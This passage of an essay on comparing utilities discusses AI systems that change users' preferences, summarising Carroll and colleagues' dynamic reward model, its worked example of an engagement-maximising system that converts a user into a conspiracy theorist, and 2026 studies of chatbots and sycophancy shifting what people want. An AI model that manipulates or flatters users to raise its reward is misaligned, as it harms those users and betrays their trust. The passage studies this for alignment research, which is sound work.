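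Suppose a scanner shows that a brain signal rises by 4 units when Ana gets tea and by 8 when Ben does. Ben may gain twice as much, or his neurons may respond twice as strongly to the same gain, and we can't tell which from his choices. The signal might also adjust to the range of options available, like the rule that rescales utilities to run from 0 to 1.

To use the signal as a common unit, researchers would first have to find one that tracks each person's gains across things as different as food, health and friendship. They would then have to measure how each brain converts gains into signal. That requires at least one event that we already know is worth the same to Ana and Ben, and researchers can't identify such an event from brain scans without assuming the conversion they are trying to measure. Someone would also have to argue that the size of this signal is what matters morally. Neither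 Worley nor de Font-Reaulx offers measurements that compare the signal between people.

A shared mechanism could still support rough comparisons. If biology and people's own reports both suggested that nobody's conversion rate was more than three times anyone else's, a signal ten times as large would be good evidence of a larger gain. Sen's partial comparability needs this kind of limit, though it wouldn't settle the conflict over the tea bag.

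### A system that profits from changing someone's tastes

Causal models matter more when the system that serves Ben is itself one of the causes of what he wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this situation with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions.
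- A, the actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads from world state s and cognitive state θ to new states s′ and θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that the person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

In this model, an action can change the person as well as the world. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model for training systems by trial and error, has a single reward function and no θ.

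In the main example, a system can either show a user conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from his original self | 10 | −100 |
| Reward from his influenced self | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of the rewards, and the user judges each step by his preferences at that moment. The first conspiracy theory has a reward of −100, but every later one has a reward of 100 because his preferences have changed.

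| Number of steps | Total for always doing nothing | Total for always showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over three or more steps, the system scores highest by converting him, although three steps of this would total −300 under his original preferences. The system does this without any instruction to manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-term engagement implicitly have this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time he clicks.

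The result depends on how we compare the rewards of the user's two selves. If we divide all of the influenced self's rewards by ten, each self still prefers the same actions as before. But showing conspiracy theories for n steps now gives a total reward of 10n − 110, which is less than the 10n for doing nothing, so the incentive to convert him disappears. This is the same problem as doubling Ben's utilities, except that both scales belong to one person. Carroll and colleagues note that comparisons between a person's selves are contested, as comparisons between people are.

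Treating the user's cognitive state as part of the world and using one reward function for everything still leaves open which self should judge each step, as with Broome's distinction between causes and objects of preference.

### Which self should the system serve?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Six of them are enough to show the difficulty.

| Whose judgement counts | In the conspiracy example | Drawback |
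|---|---|---|
| The self at each moment | Converts him if there are at least three steps | Rewards profitable manipulation |
| The final self | Converts him even if there is only one step | Ignores every earlier self |
| The initial self | Does nothing | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one |
| The current self, looking one step ahead | Does nothing, unless he is already converted | Can still favour clickbait |
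| The selves he would have had without the system | Does nothing | Gives up on helping him improve his preferences |
| Every self he could become | Does nothing | Often rules out any action at all |

Standard chatbot training on human comparisons resembles the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it and the answer may have influenced them. Serving the initial self can also go badly. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

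A better formula might not help. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI personal trainer that can nudge a tired woman to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges beforehand but is glad of them once she has exercised. The rewards and transitions are identical to those in the conspiracy example, so any formula that uses only these has to treat both cases alike, yet many people would approve of the nudges and object to the conspiracy theories.

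The definition of influence relies on a causal model. A system influences someone's rewards if those rewards develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This is the question about Ben and the advertisement, with the system in place of the advertiser. To answer it from data, Carroll and colleagues suggest observing many people and assuming that different people can share a cognitive state and that these states change in the same way for everyone. They haven't tried this on real users, and the assumptions seem doubtful for people like Ana and Ben, who could respond differently to the same advertisement.

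### Does AI change what people want?

Recent experiments suggest that it does, at least when people choose between AI and human company. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would like to discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or another person. In two of the studies, they then randomly assigned participants to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. People rated the chatbot's support above a human's only if they had chosen the chatbot. But talking to it made people more willing to choose it next time, whatever they had originally wanted.

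Because the assignment was random, the conversation probably caused the change. It may have given people information, since five minutes is long enough to discover that a chatbot listens better than expected. It could also have changed what they look for in a listener. Either effect would lead people to use chatbots more, but correct information about how chatbots perform would reverse the change only if it came from a mistaken belief.

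In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to a chatbot every day for 28 days. Their preferences moved from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports, from a study with 12 sessions over three weeks, a related effect of chatbots that flatter and agree with their users. A system scored on current satisfaction could benefit from these changes, though the experiments didn't train a system to exploit them.

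A system may not need a detailed model of someone to change them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked a chatbot for advice every day for five days. Some used an ordinary chatbot, and others used one personalised using their earlier conversations or a survey they had filled in. Several changes in how people interacted with the AI came mainly from repeated use and less from personalisation, though five days may be too short for personalisation to have its full effect.

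Other preferences seem more stable. *PRISM-X* showed people what they had written two years earlier, in 2023, about how they wanted AI to behave. 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, even though the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. This probably overstates the stability, because people may be reluctant to disown their words, and a broad statement can remain true while particular tastes change.

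Asking people what they want can also change their answers. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate, and others in which people's preferences depended on whether they chose, rated or priced the options. They propose that designers should govern how AI systems change people's preferences over time, for example by favouring changes that people endorse on reflection. To separate a system's influence on preferences from that of the questions, researchers need a comparison group that answers the same questions without using the system.
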